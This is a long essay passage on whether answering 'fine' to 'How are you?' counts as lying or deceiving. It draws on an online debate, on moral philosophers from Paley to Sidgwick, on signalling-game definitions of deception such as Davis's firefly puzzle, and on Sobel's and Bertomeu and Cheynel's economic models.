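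Achmiz complained that he couldn't tell what would prove Taylor's explanation wrong, but comparing it with his own suggests some tests. If Taylor is right that people are protecting a story in which things are fine, any bad news should be awkward, even when it is neither private nor a burden to the listener. Yet people readily complain to near-strangers about the rain or a late train. If Achmiz is right that the awkwardness comes from a fear of becoming responsible, it should fade when the speaker makes clear that she wants nothing, for instance by saying she has savings and was ready to leave anyway. Taylor's observation that an offer of help relieves the tension more than sympathy does fits his explanation at least as well as hers. Achmiz seems more convincing on this point, although both relied only on everyday experience.

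Both sides also claimed to be defending people with less power. The commenter Dacyn thought being able to answer truthfully was a privilege, because Dacyn's own troubles were almost never acceptable to talk about. Benquo agreed that asking such people not to lie may be unreasonable, but he blamed the custom for forcing them to join in the pretence that they are fine. Achmiz thought the same custom let them keep their troubles to themselves.

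The appeal to privacy makes it harder to maintain that "fine" never reports anything. Achmiz held that if "How are you?" is a greeting, "fine" is only a reply to it and can't be a lie. But if the asker really wants to know and the speaker doesn't want to tell him, "fine" is, in his view, a lie she has every right to tell. Achmiz thought the custom was useful because it lets her treat a real question as a greeting without either of them losing face.

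This works only because the greeting looks like a question and the reply looks like an answer. Benquo and Achmiz agreed that the resemblance was no coincidence, but Benquo said it got in the way of plain speech, while Achmiz considered it an advantage. By Achmiz's own account, then, some people who say "fine" are lying, and they get away with it because so many others say the same thing as a greeting.

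### Why Sacks thought everyone has to lie

Harvey Sacks, the sociologist who founded conversation analysis, had studied the same exchange decades earlier. In *Everyone has to lie*, Sacks (1975) asked how the familiar remark in his title could be true. He sorted answers to "How are you?" into neutral ones like "fine", good ones like "great" and bad ones like "lousy". After a bad answer, the listener will ask what is wrong and the speaker will have to explain. But people also follow rules about who should hear which troubles. A man whose marriage is ending would normally tell his sister before he told a colleague. Since almost anyone can ask "How are you?", everyone is eventually asked by someone who shouldn't hear the explanation, and has to lie by saying "fine" to prevent the follow-up question.

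Sacks's account supports Achmiz on why people say "fine". It relies on rules about who may hear what, which is close to Achmiz's appeal to privacy, and doesn't require a shared story that everything is well. It gives less support to the claim that the exchange conveys nothing. In Sacks's account, the speaker avoids "lousy" because the listener would treat it as a real answer and ask about it. If "How are you?" were only a greeting, "lousy" would just be an incorrect reply, and the listener would have no reason to ask about it. Sacks also calls the false answer a lie, as Taylor would.

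But he doesn't show that the listener believes it. Loughborough University's *Everybody has to lie* (2019), a short article by conversation researchers, describes two colleagues who pass in a corridor. One may conclude from the way the other says "fine thanks" that she is not fine but isn't going to say more right now. If so, her false statement has left her colleague with a true belief.

### Polite formulas in older moral philosophy

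William Paley made nearly the same argument as gjm's about "fine" in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785). He treated a lie as a broken promise. Someone who speaks seriously tacitly promises to tell the truth, because he knows that the listener expects it. Where nobody expects it, he breaks no promise. Paley's examples include the compliments at the end of a letter and a servant's statement that his master is not at home. Both arguments share a weakness, since they depend on every listener knowing what to expect.

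Immanuel Kant asked in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) whether it is a lie to sign a letter "your obedient servant", and remarked that this deceives nobody. He then considered a harder case, in which an author asks a reader how he likes the author's book. A witty reader could avoid the question with a joke, but few people always have one ready, and the author will take the slightest hesitation as an insult. Kant left open whether the reader may then say what the author wants to hear. Yudkowsky raised essentially the same difficulty about people who can't think of "Getting along" in time.

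Kant was stricter than Paley about "not at home". He imagined a servant who says this on his master's orders, allowing the master to slip away and commit a crime that a guard at the door would have prevented. Kant thought the servant had lied and shared the blame.

Henry Sidgwick offered a way to reconcile such judgements in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought that polite phrases become less deceptive over time. A man who says that he "has great pleasure in accepting" a tiresome invitation is using words that probably once misled people. If they no longer do, it is over-scrupulous by the standards of common sense to refuse to use them. Common sense is less clear when the change is incomplete and some people may still be deceived. Sidgwick's example was telling an inconvenient visitor from the country that one is "not at home". A visitor from the town would know that this means "not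 receiving guests", but the one from the country may take it literally.

Taylor gave a similar history of "How are you?" but drew a different lesson. She supposed that people once asked out of real concern, and that the custom was corrupted when they began to lie and to ask without caring. Achmiz called this a just-so story, and Taylor offered no evidence for it beyond her general picture of how people behave. Even if the story is true, it doesn't settle what the words mean today. Sidgwick's question about who might still be deceived is more useful because someone could find out the answer.

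One commenter on *Meta-Honesty* recalled reading that immigrants who start companies often don't know which lies investors expect of them. A founder who admits that no other investor is interested will not get the money, because founders customarily say there is plenty of interest. A foreigner could just as easily take "fine" literally.

In *Speech Matters* (2014), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that the usual presumption that people speak truthfully is suspended in some contexts. This is justified only if the suspension serves a worthwhile purpose that depends on it, and if both the suspension and the reason for it are open to public view. Greetings plausibly meet these conditions, since they let people be friendly without having to account for themselves. Her publicity requirement seems weaker than Taylor's requirement of common knowledge. The foreigner could have learned the custom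 by asking, so the woman might not have lied to him even if he believed her.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Part of the quarrel was over the word "lie". The commenter Zvi observed that calling something a lie normally means calling it wrong, so people who think a falsehood is harmless are tempted to deny that it is a lie. Achmiz first said that people may lie freely when asked how they are, and later said that a reply to a greeting can't be a lie. Benquo insisted that he was accusing people only of lying in a socially approved way, not of acting wrongly. None of this affects what an ordinary person should do, because both Taylor and Achmiz would let her say "fine".

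Taylor and Achmiz also meant different things by "honesty". Taylor meant trying to give the listener accurate beliefs, with a strong preference for literally true statements. Achmiz asked whether this would require a literal answer that neither person expected or wanted and that would harm them both. He refused to call a policy honest if it required such an answer. Taylor replied that it depended on the situation, especially on whether it was common knowledge that the words were not meant as true.

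That part of the dispute is factual. If the custom is common knowledge, Taylor has to treat "fine" like a line in a play. If many listeners still take it as some assurance that the speaker is well, gjm is wrong that nobody is giving any information. The two sides also disagree about how much the custom hinders people who really want to know how someone is, and whether small falsehoods make larger ones more likely.

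Listeners may not mind a false "fine." *Meta-Honesty* quotes the abstract of *The surprising costs of silence*, which reports seven experiments with 3,883 participants. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a lie meant to help the listener, while listeners often thought the opposite, because they cared more about whether the deception helped or harmed them. The woman's acquaintance might therefore prefer a cheerful "fine" to an obvious evasion. However, her "fine" mainly protects herself, so the result may not apply to it. Even if it does, a listener can be deceived without minding it.

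How honestly people answer "How are you?" may also differ between groups. A participant who had just moved to Berkeley reported that people in the rationalist community there, from which LessWrong draws many of its readers, were more likely to answer the question honestly and less likely to ask it if they didn't want to know. Achmiz had noticed the same thing and said it made their gatherings feel less welcoming. Someone used to those gatherings would have more reason to believe the woman's "fine" than one of Achmiz's casual acquaintances would, so the same answer could deceive the first person but not the second.

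## The view that a signal means whatever it makes probable

The commenters disagreed about what "fine" means as an answer to "How are you?". One way to settle this is to look only at when people say it. On this view, "fine" means whatever a listener who knew people's habits could infer from hearing it. The idea comes from the study of signalling games, which applies the same models to people and fireflies. It makes some questions about deception precise enough to answer by calculation, but it also makes lying surprisingly hard to define.

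### How a meaningless signal acquires meaning

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the basic game in *Convention* (1969). A speaker sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal to a listener, who can't see the state and has to choose an act. Each state has one right act. If the listener chooses it, both players get the same reward, and otherwise neither gets anything.

This example is adapted from *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019). A man phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet, but she can only whistle. If she whistles high for rain and low for sunshine, and he brings an umbrella only when he hears the high whistle, both are happy. They would do just as well with the whistles swapped. Either arrangement is an equilibrium, so convention alone determines which whistle means rain.

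The players don't have to plan any of this. *Signals* (Skyrms 2008) describes a simple kind of learning that uses urns. The speaker has an urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for signals, and the listener has an urn for each signal, filled with balls that stand for acts. Each draws a ball at random and does what it indicates. If the act is right, both put their ball back and add another of the same kind. Mathematicians have proved that, with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, the players end up with a perfect code with probability one. Larger games are less reliable. *Deception as Cooperation* (Martínez 2019) cites simulations of natural selection with three states in which just under 5% of starting points never led to a perfect code.

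All this depends on both sides gaining when the listener gets it right. If the speaker gained only when the listener was wrong, she would have a reason to break up any pattern he could use, and no code would develop.

### Measuring what a signal tells the listener

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it moves the probabilities of the possible states. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, sets out the formula. For each state S, the signal carries this much information in favour of S:

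log2(P(S | signal) / P(S))

A signal that doubles the probability of rain carries 1 bit in favour of rain, and one that halves it carries −1 bit. The signal's content is the list of these numbers, one for each possible state of the world. An ordinary statement such as "it's not raining" is a special case because it reduces the probability of some state, here rain, to zero.

Godfrey-Smith doubts that a signal's content should be a list of changes in probability, and suggests using the new probabilities instead. A man deciding whether to bring an umbrella needs to know how likely rain is now, not how much that probability has just risen. On either version, the content depends on the speaker's habits and on how common the states are, and it can be worked out without knowing what the signal is supposed to mean.

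In the published version of his book (2010), Skyrms used this measure to define deception. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. It is deceptive if the speaker systematically sends misinformation that benefits the speaker and harms the listener. The definition doesn't mention beliefs or intentions, so it can apply to animals and even bacteria. The speaker's benefit takes the place of an intention because a signal that benefits the speaker tends to recur, and its effect on the listener is then not accidental.

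### A predator copies a mating flash

Female *Photuris* fireflies sometimes imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Zack Davis bases a puzzle on this in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, using invented predator and prey species. Davis counts a signal as deceptive if it benefits the speaker and lowers the probability that the listener assigns to the true state.

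A prey firefly is exploring a new part of the forest. The table shows how likely it should think each possibility is before and after it sees a flash.

| What the area contains | Before any flash | After a flash, if only mates flash | After a flash, if mates and predators both flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mate | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| A predator | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

At first only potential mates flash, so the prey can be certain that a flash means a mate. Then a mutant predator copies the signal. The prey still responds in the old way, so it lowers the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0 just when one is there. The predator gets a meal, and this is deception on Davis's definition.

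Over many generations, the prey adapt to the new odds. If every mate and every predator flashes, the probability of a mate after a flash is

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

and the probability of a predator is 1/3. A mate was twice as likely as a predator before the flash and is still twice as likely after it, so the flash doesn't favour either. It only rules out the possibility that the area is empty. A prey firefly that sees a predator's flash now doubles the probability it gives to the truth, from 1/6 to 1/3. The copied flash is therefore no longer deceptive on this definition, although the predator is doing exactly what it did before.

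Davis asks whether we should accept this and, if so, stop calling the flash a "mating signal" and call it a signal for mating or luring prey. The new label would describe the information in the flash more accurately, but it would leave out that the predator is exploiting a code that exists because it helps mates find each other.

Skyrms's own definition avoids this result, because it also counts any increase in the probability of a false state as misinformation. The predator's flash raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3, so it still carries misinformation. But a real mate's flash also carries misinformation by this test, because it raises the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3. The two flashes differ only in that the predator benefits at the prey's expense.

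### Is it misleading to rule something out?

Don Fallis and Peter Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, think Skyrms's test for misinformation is far too broad. They imagine a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so the probability that the ball is under the first cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and likewise for the second. One of those two is also empty, so the probability of something false has risen. Yet you have obviously learned something about where the ball is, and nobody has misled you.

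Fallis and Lewis would call a signal misleading only if it makes the listener's probabilities less accurate overall. Once the fireflies have adapted, the copied flash works just like the empty cup. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash is then neither misleading nor deceptive, though they grant that it seems deceptive and that the predator is being sneaky.

Fallis and Lewis also criticize Skyrms's test for whether the speaker benefits, which compares her reward with what she would have got if the listener had known the truth. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the speaker 4 instead of 0, but she could have earned 12 by sending a signal that gave the listener no information. The misleading signal passes Skyrms's test, but it looks more like a mistake than a deception. For deception, they require some reason to expect the speaker to keep sending the signal, such as its being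 part of an equilibrium. They also drop the condition that the listener must lose out, because people are often deceived for their own good.

A listener who knows how often people lie can still be deceived, despite what the firefly case might suggest. A commenter on Davis's post imagined a population in which 49% are good and tell the truth, 49% are evil and admit it, and 2% are evil and lie about it. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. You should now be 49/51, or 96%, confident that he is. If he is an evil liar, he has lowered the probability you give to his being evil from 51% to 4%, even though you knew all the percentages and reasoned correctly. Unlike in the firefly case, most evil people here don't copy the good ones, so "yes" is still strong evidence of goodness.

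However, the same commenter pointed out that the answer also raises the probability that the stranger is an evil liar, from 2% to 3.9%. If the possible states are "good" and "evil", his answer takes you further from the truth. If they are "good", "evil and truthful" and "evil and lying", it takes you slightly closer on Davis's measure. The formula gives no reason to prefer one list to the other. It seems natural to choose the list that matters for deciding whether to befriend him, but then the verdict depends on what you want to know as well as on the signal.

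Another comment showed that the choice of measure matters. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to lie in any of four directions. Two witnesses in three are helpful, and the third points in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, but a hostile witness says "south". The probability of north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so on Davis's measure the searcher is better informed. Yet the probability of south has risen to 2/3, and he sets off in the opposite direction from the object. The Brier score, a common alternative that adds up the squared errors over all the possibilities, gives a more sensible result, with the searcher's error rising from 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis note that philosophers have not agreed on the right measure of accuracy.

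### A fair arrangement that counts as deceptive

Martínez raises a different problem, using a game that Skyrms invented. Fallis and Lewis illustrate the game with an imaginary species whose females signal their type to males, who then choose where to mate. The three types are equally common. In each cell, the first number is the female's reward and the second is the male's.

| Type of female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
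|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females both prefer the beach. If they send the same signal, the male can't tell them apart, and he chooses the beach because it guarantees him a payoff of 8, while dry land or water would give him 5 on average. Skyrms counted this as deception, because an amphibious female's signal raises the probability that she is terrestrial. Godfrey-Smith disagreed, because she has in effect said "I am terrestrial or amphibious", which is true, and only declined to say more.

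Martínez looks at the whole arrangement instead of single signals. He treats the speaker and listener as joint managers of a channel that turns states into acts, and asks how well it serves each of them. If the females pool their signals in this way, they earn 10 on average and the males earn 8.67. If the females reveal enough for the males always to choose the best place for themselves, the females average 4.67 and the males 10. A compromise halfway between the two gives the females 7.33 and the males 9.33.

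One way to reach this compromise is for terrestrial females to send the signal for "beach" 70% of the time and amphibious females 30% of the time. When an amphibious female sends it, the male lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 33% to 30%, and she earns 10 instead of 2. Her signal is therefore deceptive on Skyrms's definition. It is also misleading on all three standard accuracy measures that Martínez checked, so the correction proposed by Fallis and Lewis doesn't remove the problem. Yet someone trying to treat both sides fairly might have designed this arrangement.

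Martínez is willing to keep the word "deception" for such signals, but he complains that it leads people to describe a cooperative arrangement as manipulation. He argues that if anyone is manipulating here, listeners can do it too, by refusing to act in ways that suit the speaker.

The example is less of a problem for Skyrms than it first appears. A fair arrangement can include deceptive moves, as a friendly game of poker does. The compromise is also not an equilibrium, because a terrestrial female would do better by always signalling "beach". Something other than the players' own interests would have to keep them to it.

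Davis replied in *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* (2021) with a human example. During a shortage of protective equipment, a public health agency advises people not to buy face masks, so that doctors can have them. The advice seems dishonest if people take it as a statement about how to avoid disease. But in a signalling game a signal has no fixed meaning apart from the states and acts it connects, so the agency is only steering people towards the acts it thinks best. Davis still thinks a single signal can be deceptive, depending on whether the system of signals it belongs to has been shaped to reflect the facts people need for their decisions or to control what other people decide.

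One commenter objected that a game played only once leaves out the agency's loss of credibility, which would reduce its influence the next time it gave advice. Another thought deception stands out against a background of people who use the same signals helpfully. Deceivers depend on those people, because a listener who can't tell the two groups apart must either put up with being misled or trust everyone less.

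### Bringing back content and intent

Skyrms later accepted that information alone isn't enough to determine a signal's meaning. He and Barrett point out that if the copied flash simply meant "a mate or a hungry predator", no flash could ever be false, and neither could human speech. They propose that a signal gets its meaning from situations in which speaker and listener have the same interests. On this account, "wolf" keeps its meaning however often the boy cries it falsely. The predator's flash likewise means "I am a mate", so it is false even after the prey have adapted. Davis also favours this solution.

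Skyrms and Barrett support this view with a simulation based on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes give false alarm calls to scare others away from food. The simulated players first learned an honest alarm code. The speaker then learned to give false alarms whenever it was safe, which was about a quarter of the time, and succeeded in about 90% of these cases. The code usually survived, but when opportunities to lie were much more common, the lies eventually destroyed the signals' meaning.

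In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), Fallis and Lewis also changed their position on mimicry and offered a new account of content on which the mimic does mislead and deceive. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, define a trait as deceptive if its function is to put the observer in the mental state that the thing it copies would produce, but with false content. This definition fits the copied flash, whose function presumably stays the same after the prey adapt. But it relies on the idea of false content, which is missing if a signal means only what it makes probable.

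Several commenters on Davis's original post thought the view left out the speaker's understanding of the listener. One distinguished intentional lying from unintentional misleading. The predator doesn't know what its prey believes, and its flash is a product of evolution. A hungry person who imitated the flash to catch a firefly would be lying, because he would be using his knowledge of how the firefly interprets it. Another commenter described a bored person who shouts "Fire!" because he knows Sarah will jump. He can predict what she will infer and choose his words accordingly, rather than just repeat a signal that has worked before.

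This seems closer to the ordinary idea of a lie, but it requires knowledge of the speaker's mind, which Skyrms's approach was meant to do without.

### What the view implies about "fine"

Suppose one acquaintance in five is not fine, but everyone says "fine" regardless. A listener who knows this learns nothing from the answer. The probability that the speaker is not fine stays at 20%, so the woman who is about to lose her job has not misled him. This supports gjm's view that "fine" isn't deceptive, but it doesn't rely on common knowledge. The listener only has to know how often people say it.

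The result changes if some people break the custom. If half of those who are not fine admit it, a listener who hears "fine" should lower the probability that the speaker is not fine to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80) = 11%

The woman's "fine" now moves him away from the truth, however familiar he is with the custom. This holds on every reasonable measure of accuracy because there are only two states. Oddly, a false "fine" is more misleading when people are generally more honest. If nine in ten of those who are not fine said so, her answer would lower the probability that she is not fine to 2.4%.

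Someone could still defend her by dividing the states differently, since her answer makes her exact situation slightly more probable. People who are not fine and hide it make up 10% of the population and 11% of those who say "fine". But the acquaintance presumably wants to know whether she is well, and on that question her answer leaves him further from the truth.

Whether this is deception also depends on who gains or loses. The woman benefits by avoiding an awkward conversation, but her acquaintance may be glad to avoid it too. If so, her answer isn't deceptive on Skyrms's definition, which requires the listener to end up worse off, but it can be on the definition that Fallis and Lewis prefer.

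None of these calculations depends on what she was trying to do. Suppose a second woman in the same position says "fine" because she wants the acquaintance to lend her money and thinks he won't if he knows about her job. If he knows only how often people say "fine", both answers change his probabilities by the same amount, and both women benefit. Yet most people would judge the second much more harshly. The difference might show up in what the women would do if the acquaintance started to treat "fine" as a sign of trouble. The second woman would look for another way to reassure him, while someone who was only returning a greeting would have no reason to. A theory of signals could take account of this only by considering how each woman chooses her words as well as how often people say them.

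## The view that lying and deceiving are separate acts

If a signal means only what it makes probable, it is hard to say what makes a statement false, and therefore what makes it a lie. Sobel avoids this difficulty by judging lying by the speaker's words and deception by the beliefs she expects them to produce. Whether she has done damage depends on what the listener then does.

### Lying, deception and damage defined

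In Sobel's model, the speaker knows which of several states the world is in and the listener doesn't. Their language has a sentence for each state and for each group of states, such as "I'm well" or "I'm either well or a little tired". The speaker lies if the accepted meaning of her sentence excludes the true state. She tells the truth if it includes the true state, and the whole truth if it includes only that state. A message without an accepted meaning, such as a large bet in poker, is neither true nor a lie.

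Sobel's definition of lying doesn't depend on why the speaker spoke or whether anyone believes her. It therefore counts most ironic remarks as lies, though people don't usually call them that. Sobel finds some support in an experiment by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who wrote eight stories covering every combination of three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and she intends to deceive. The four stories that people most often classed as lies were the four in which the speaker believed her statement was false. But the other two elements also affected people's answers, so Sobel's definition leaves out something they consider.

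To decide whether a message is deceptive, Sobel compares it with the other messages the speaker could have sent. Let B(s | m) be the probability that the listener gives to state s after hearing m. Then m is deceptive if there is another message, n, such that for every state s

B(s | m) = p × B(s | n) + (1 − p) × W(s)

Here p is less than 1, and W stands for completely wrong beliefs, which give the true state zero probability. After the alternative n, the listener must give the true state some probability. So m leaves the listener with a mix of the beliefs he would have had after n and completely wrong ones. When there are only two possible states, this means that n would have made the true one more probable than m does.

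A message is damaging if a different message would have led the listener to make a better choice for himself, given the true state of the world. Sobel (2023), in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, gives the example of Volkswagen, which advertised its diesel cars as environmentally friendly although they had hidden devices for cheating emissions tests. The deception was that buyers formed false beliefs about the cars, and the damage was that they bought the wrong one.

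### Lies that don't deceive and truths that do

Suppose two friends secretly agree to say "yes" for no and "no" for yes. By the usual meanings of the words, all their answers are lies, yet they understand each other perfectly. Sobel proves that speakers could recode any informative pattern of cheap talk this way, so that they always lie and listeners learn just as much.

A lie also deceives nobody if the listener would ignore whatever the speaker said. A footballer about to take a penalty might tell the goalkeeper "I'm going left" and then shoot right. Since their interests are directly opposed, a sensible goalkeeper ignores the announcement. The same is true of exaggeration that listeners expect and fully discount.

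Sobel's example of a truth that deceives comes from an earlier model, in which a speaker who secretly opposes the listener starts by telling him the truth. A double agent, for instance, might pass on accurate reports. Each report makes the listener more confident that she is on his side, though she isn't, and she can exploit his trust later.

People can deceive a listener who knows how often they lie, as the example of the evil liars showed. Sobel finds that this can happen even in equilibrium if the speaker has private information. In one of his examples, from the economist Kristóf Madarász, a builder knows whether a job meets the required standard, and half of all jobs do. She gains 1 by reporting that it does, but loses 4 if the client has the job inspected and the report turns out to be false. Inspections cost some clients more than others. If these costs are suitably spread, there is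 an equilibrium in which she passes a third of the substandard jobs and a quarter of clients inspect the jobs she passes. A false report then gains her 1 − 4 × 1/4 = 0 on average, so she has no reason to lie more or less often.

A client who hears that his job meets the standard should believe it with probability

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 1/3) = 75%

If the job is substandard, the builder has deceived her listener, because admitting it would have lowered his confidence that the work is sound to zero. He could avoid being deceived by ignoring all her reports, but he would then know less. Sobel notes that a listener may reasonably prefer an arrangement in which he is sometimes deceived.

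### Applying the definitions to "fine"

If the accepted meaning of "fine" is "I'm well", the woman who is about to lose her job has lied. Achmiz's claim that a reply to a greeting can't be a lie amounts to saying that "fine" doesn't mean that in this exchange.

Whether she deceived her acquaintance depends on what he would have believed if she had said "not great". If half of the people who are not fine admit it, then after hearing "fine" he thinks there is an 11% chance that she is not fine. He would have been certain of it if she had said "not great", so her answer is deceptive.

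Sobel's definition gives a more surprising result when everyone says "fine". Her answer is still deceptive if he would have believed "not great", even though it was not deceptive on the view based only on information. It is non-deceptive only if he would have ignored "not great" too, perhaps because he takes any unusual reply for a joke.

Sobel considered judging messages against what the listener believed beforehand, which would clear the woman of deceiving her acquaintance. One objection was that a speaker might then have no way to avoid deceiving, because every available message would make the listener's beliefs worse. Under his own definition, a speaker always has at least one message that doesn't deceive. This is an advantage for a theory that might be used to assign blame, since the woman could have told her acquaintance the truth and chose not to.

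The disadvantage is that almost all ordinary talk is deceptive under this test. A message is deceptive if it leaves the listener less than certain of the truth when the speaker could have made him certain. "I'd rather not say" would be deceptive because it leaves doubt that "not great" would remove. Even a contented person who says "fine" is deceiving if "really well, actually" would have been more convincing. Sobel accepts that telling part of the truth is deceptive when the speaker could have told all of it, but most people would call this reticence.

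Taylor would object that this puts an open refusal in the same class as a false answer. Sobel can still distinguish them, because the false answer is also a lie and the refusal isn't. But then anyone asking whether "fine" is worse than a refusal has to look at the lie, and calling both deceptive adds little.

Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, take nearly the opposite view. They define a speaker as deceptive only if she departs from the habits the listener expects and so gives him different beliefs from the ones he should have had. If everyone always says "fine", nobody is deceiving under this definition, because listeners expect that answer.

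This excuses too much in other cases. In an example based on theirs, one used car in three is sound, and a buyer will take a car if he thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being sound. A dealer recommends every sound car and half of the faulty ones. Buyers know this, so her recommendation raises the probability that a car is sound from 33% to 50%, which is enough for them to buy. Half of those who buy get a faulty car. Eilat and Neeman wouldn't count any of this as deception, since the dealer is following the pattern that buyers expect. Sobel would count every recommendation of a faulty car, because the dealer could have warned the buyer. His verdict seems closer to what the buyer would say.

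### What the listener has to decide

The comparison becomes harder when there are more than two states. Suppose the woman could be well, in some trouble or in serious trouble, and her acquaintance would interpret her answers as follows.

| How she might be | His belief after "fine" | His belief after "not great" |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 90% | 0% |
| In some trouble | 9% | 60% |
| In serious trouble | 1% | 40% |

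She is in some trouble, and "not great" would make him far more confident of this than "fine" does, but it would also make him worry about something worse. He thinks some trouble is nine times as likely as serious trouble after hearing "fine", but would think it only one and a half times as likely after hearing "not great". "Fine" is therefore not deceptive on Sobel's original definition if these are the only two answers.

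In his 2023 talk, Sobel gave several definitions of "further from the truth" and matched each to a kind of decision. The original definition suits a listener who has one right act for each state, such as a customer choosing which product to buy. Under a looser definition, a message is deceptive whenever another message would have given the true state a higher probability, so "fine" is deceptive. A third definition suits a listener with a yes-or-no decision. If the acquaintance only has to decide whether to offer help, and she would welcome it in either kind of trouble, "fine" is deceptive because it lowers the probability that she needs help from 100% to 10%.

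This partly answers the complaint that the verdict changes with how we divide up the possibilities, a complaint that also applies to the information-based definitions. The right division depends on what the listener has to decide. This reply doesn't answer the complaint that the definition covers too much. If she could say "I'm losing my job, but I'll manage" and be believed, her "fine" would be deceptive on all three definitions.

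Damage is a narrower test. An acquaintance who knew of a vacancy and would gladly have mentioned it has lost the chance, but one who would have nodded and walked on whatever she said has lost nothing. Sobel shows that if speaker and listener want exactly the same outcome, no equilibrium message can damage the listener. If both would rather avoid the conversation, "fine" may therefore be a lie and a deception without damaging the listener.

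### A model with separate costs for lying and deceiving

Separating the two acts raises a practical question: which of them should an institution penalize? Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, study a speaker who pays for each separately. She might be a manager reporting on her company to investors. She has private information, s, about its value, θ. The accounting rules are imperfect, so the figure they prescribe is s + x, where x is an error that she can see and the investors can't. She reports a figure r, and they form an estimate P(r) of the value. Her utility is

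u = P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E(θ | s))²

The first term is her gain from a high estimate. The second is the cost of lying, which grows with the distance between her report and the figure the rules prescribe. The third is the cost of deception, which grows with the distance between the investors' estimate and her own, E(θ | s). Deception here is the gap between the investors' beliefs and hers, and unlike Sobel's definition, it involves no comparison with other messages.

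The investors know her incentives and allow for them. The table shows the equilibrium when she knows the value exactly and the error x has an average of zero and the same standard deviation as the value. That standard deviation is the unit. Bias is the average amount by which her report exceeds s.

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Bias | Uncertainty left after the report | Speaker's average penalty |
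|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 44% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 1% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 1% | 4.18 |

Raising the cost of lying reduces bias but makes the report less informative, as the second and third rows show. The manager stays closer to the prescribed figure, so she inflates less but passes on more of the error in the rules. If deceiving costs her nothing, she passes on all of that error, and raising the cost of lying reduces bias but investors learn nothing more.

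Raising the cost of deception has the opposite effects. She now wants the investors' estimate to match her own, so she corrects for the error, and her report becomes more informative. But investors respond more strongly to each extra unit she reports, which makes inflating the report more tempting. The cost of deception doesn't restrain her from doing so, because investors expect the average inflation and subtract it.

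As the penalty for a given lie approaches zero, the speaker's report comes to reveal everything she knows, but its bias and the penalties she incurs grow without limit. If the penalty is exactly zero, nothing ties her figures to the facts, and this kind of equilibrium conveys no information. Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that when lying and deception are penalized separately, the way to get nearly full information with the smallest expected penalty is to penalize deception very heavily and tolerate some lying. An extra penalty for reports that are both untrue and deceptive can reduce the speaker's expected penalty further, to nearly zero.

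These results don't transfer easily to "fine". The manager can always report a higher number, and investors can subtract what they expect her to have added. "How are you?" has only a few usual answers, so a contented person can't keep choosing stronger ones to be distinguished from people who are hiding something. But caring only about literal truth has a similar effect in both cases. A woman who won't say anything false but doesn't mind misleading people can answer "I'm fine" in the narrow sense that she doesn't need a doctor, which leaves the listener with an imprecise answer.

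### Where accepted meanings come from

The example of the friends who swap "yes" and "no" also exposes a weakness in Sobel's definition of lying. As with the high and low whistles, the game can't determine what the words mean, so Sobel has to take their accepted meanings from outside the game. Someone who thinks that use fixes meaning could reply that the friends' "yes" means no.

Other economists have tried to connect the two kinds of meaning. Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, Meaning and Games*, also start from given meanings, but add that people prefer honesty when nothing else is at stake, which gives speakers a reason to use words in the accepted way. Blume (2022), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, studies how meanings in use form when people already share a language to some degree, and finds that the predictions depend on how much they share. Suzuki (2025), in *Communication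 frictions and equilibrium pragmatics*, models how new meanings develop from the use of an existing language when the listener may understand only the conventional meaning.

Suzuki's model fits "fine" best, because the word can serve as a greeting among people who know the custom while keeping its older meaning for a foreigner who doesn't. However, none of this work establishes what "fine" is now accepted to mean in reply to "How are you?", and Sobel's verdict that the woman lied depends on that meaning. The verdict on deception is more secure, because it depends only on what listeners would believe.

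### Deception without an intention to deceive

Sobel informally describes deception as a deliberate attempt to create incorrect beliefs, but his formal definition doesn't mention any aim. It requires only that the speaker can predict what the listener will believe after each message. Under this definition, a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare a patient pain has deceived him, even if she regrets leaving him with a false impression. If she had misjudged how he would take her words, she might have misled him without deceiving him.

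Many philosophers would say that foreseeing a false belief is different from intending it. Sobel has another concept, the charade, that comes closer to intention. A message is a charade if the speaker would have preferred to send a different one had the listener already known the truth, and a bluff if it is also deceptive. Pure cheap talk has no charades, because a speaker whose listener already knows the truth neither gains nor loses by what she says. This may not hold if people have at least the slight preference for honesty that Demichelis and Weibull assume.

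The woman who says "fine" because she wants a loan is bluffing, since she would then have no reason to say it to someone who knew about her job. A woman who is only returning a greeting might still say it to that person, as people often do to colleagues who know about their troubles. Her "fine" can deceive a listener who doesn't know, but it isn't a bluff. This is close to the difference gjm and Achmiz had in mind between following a script and making a report.

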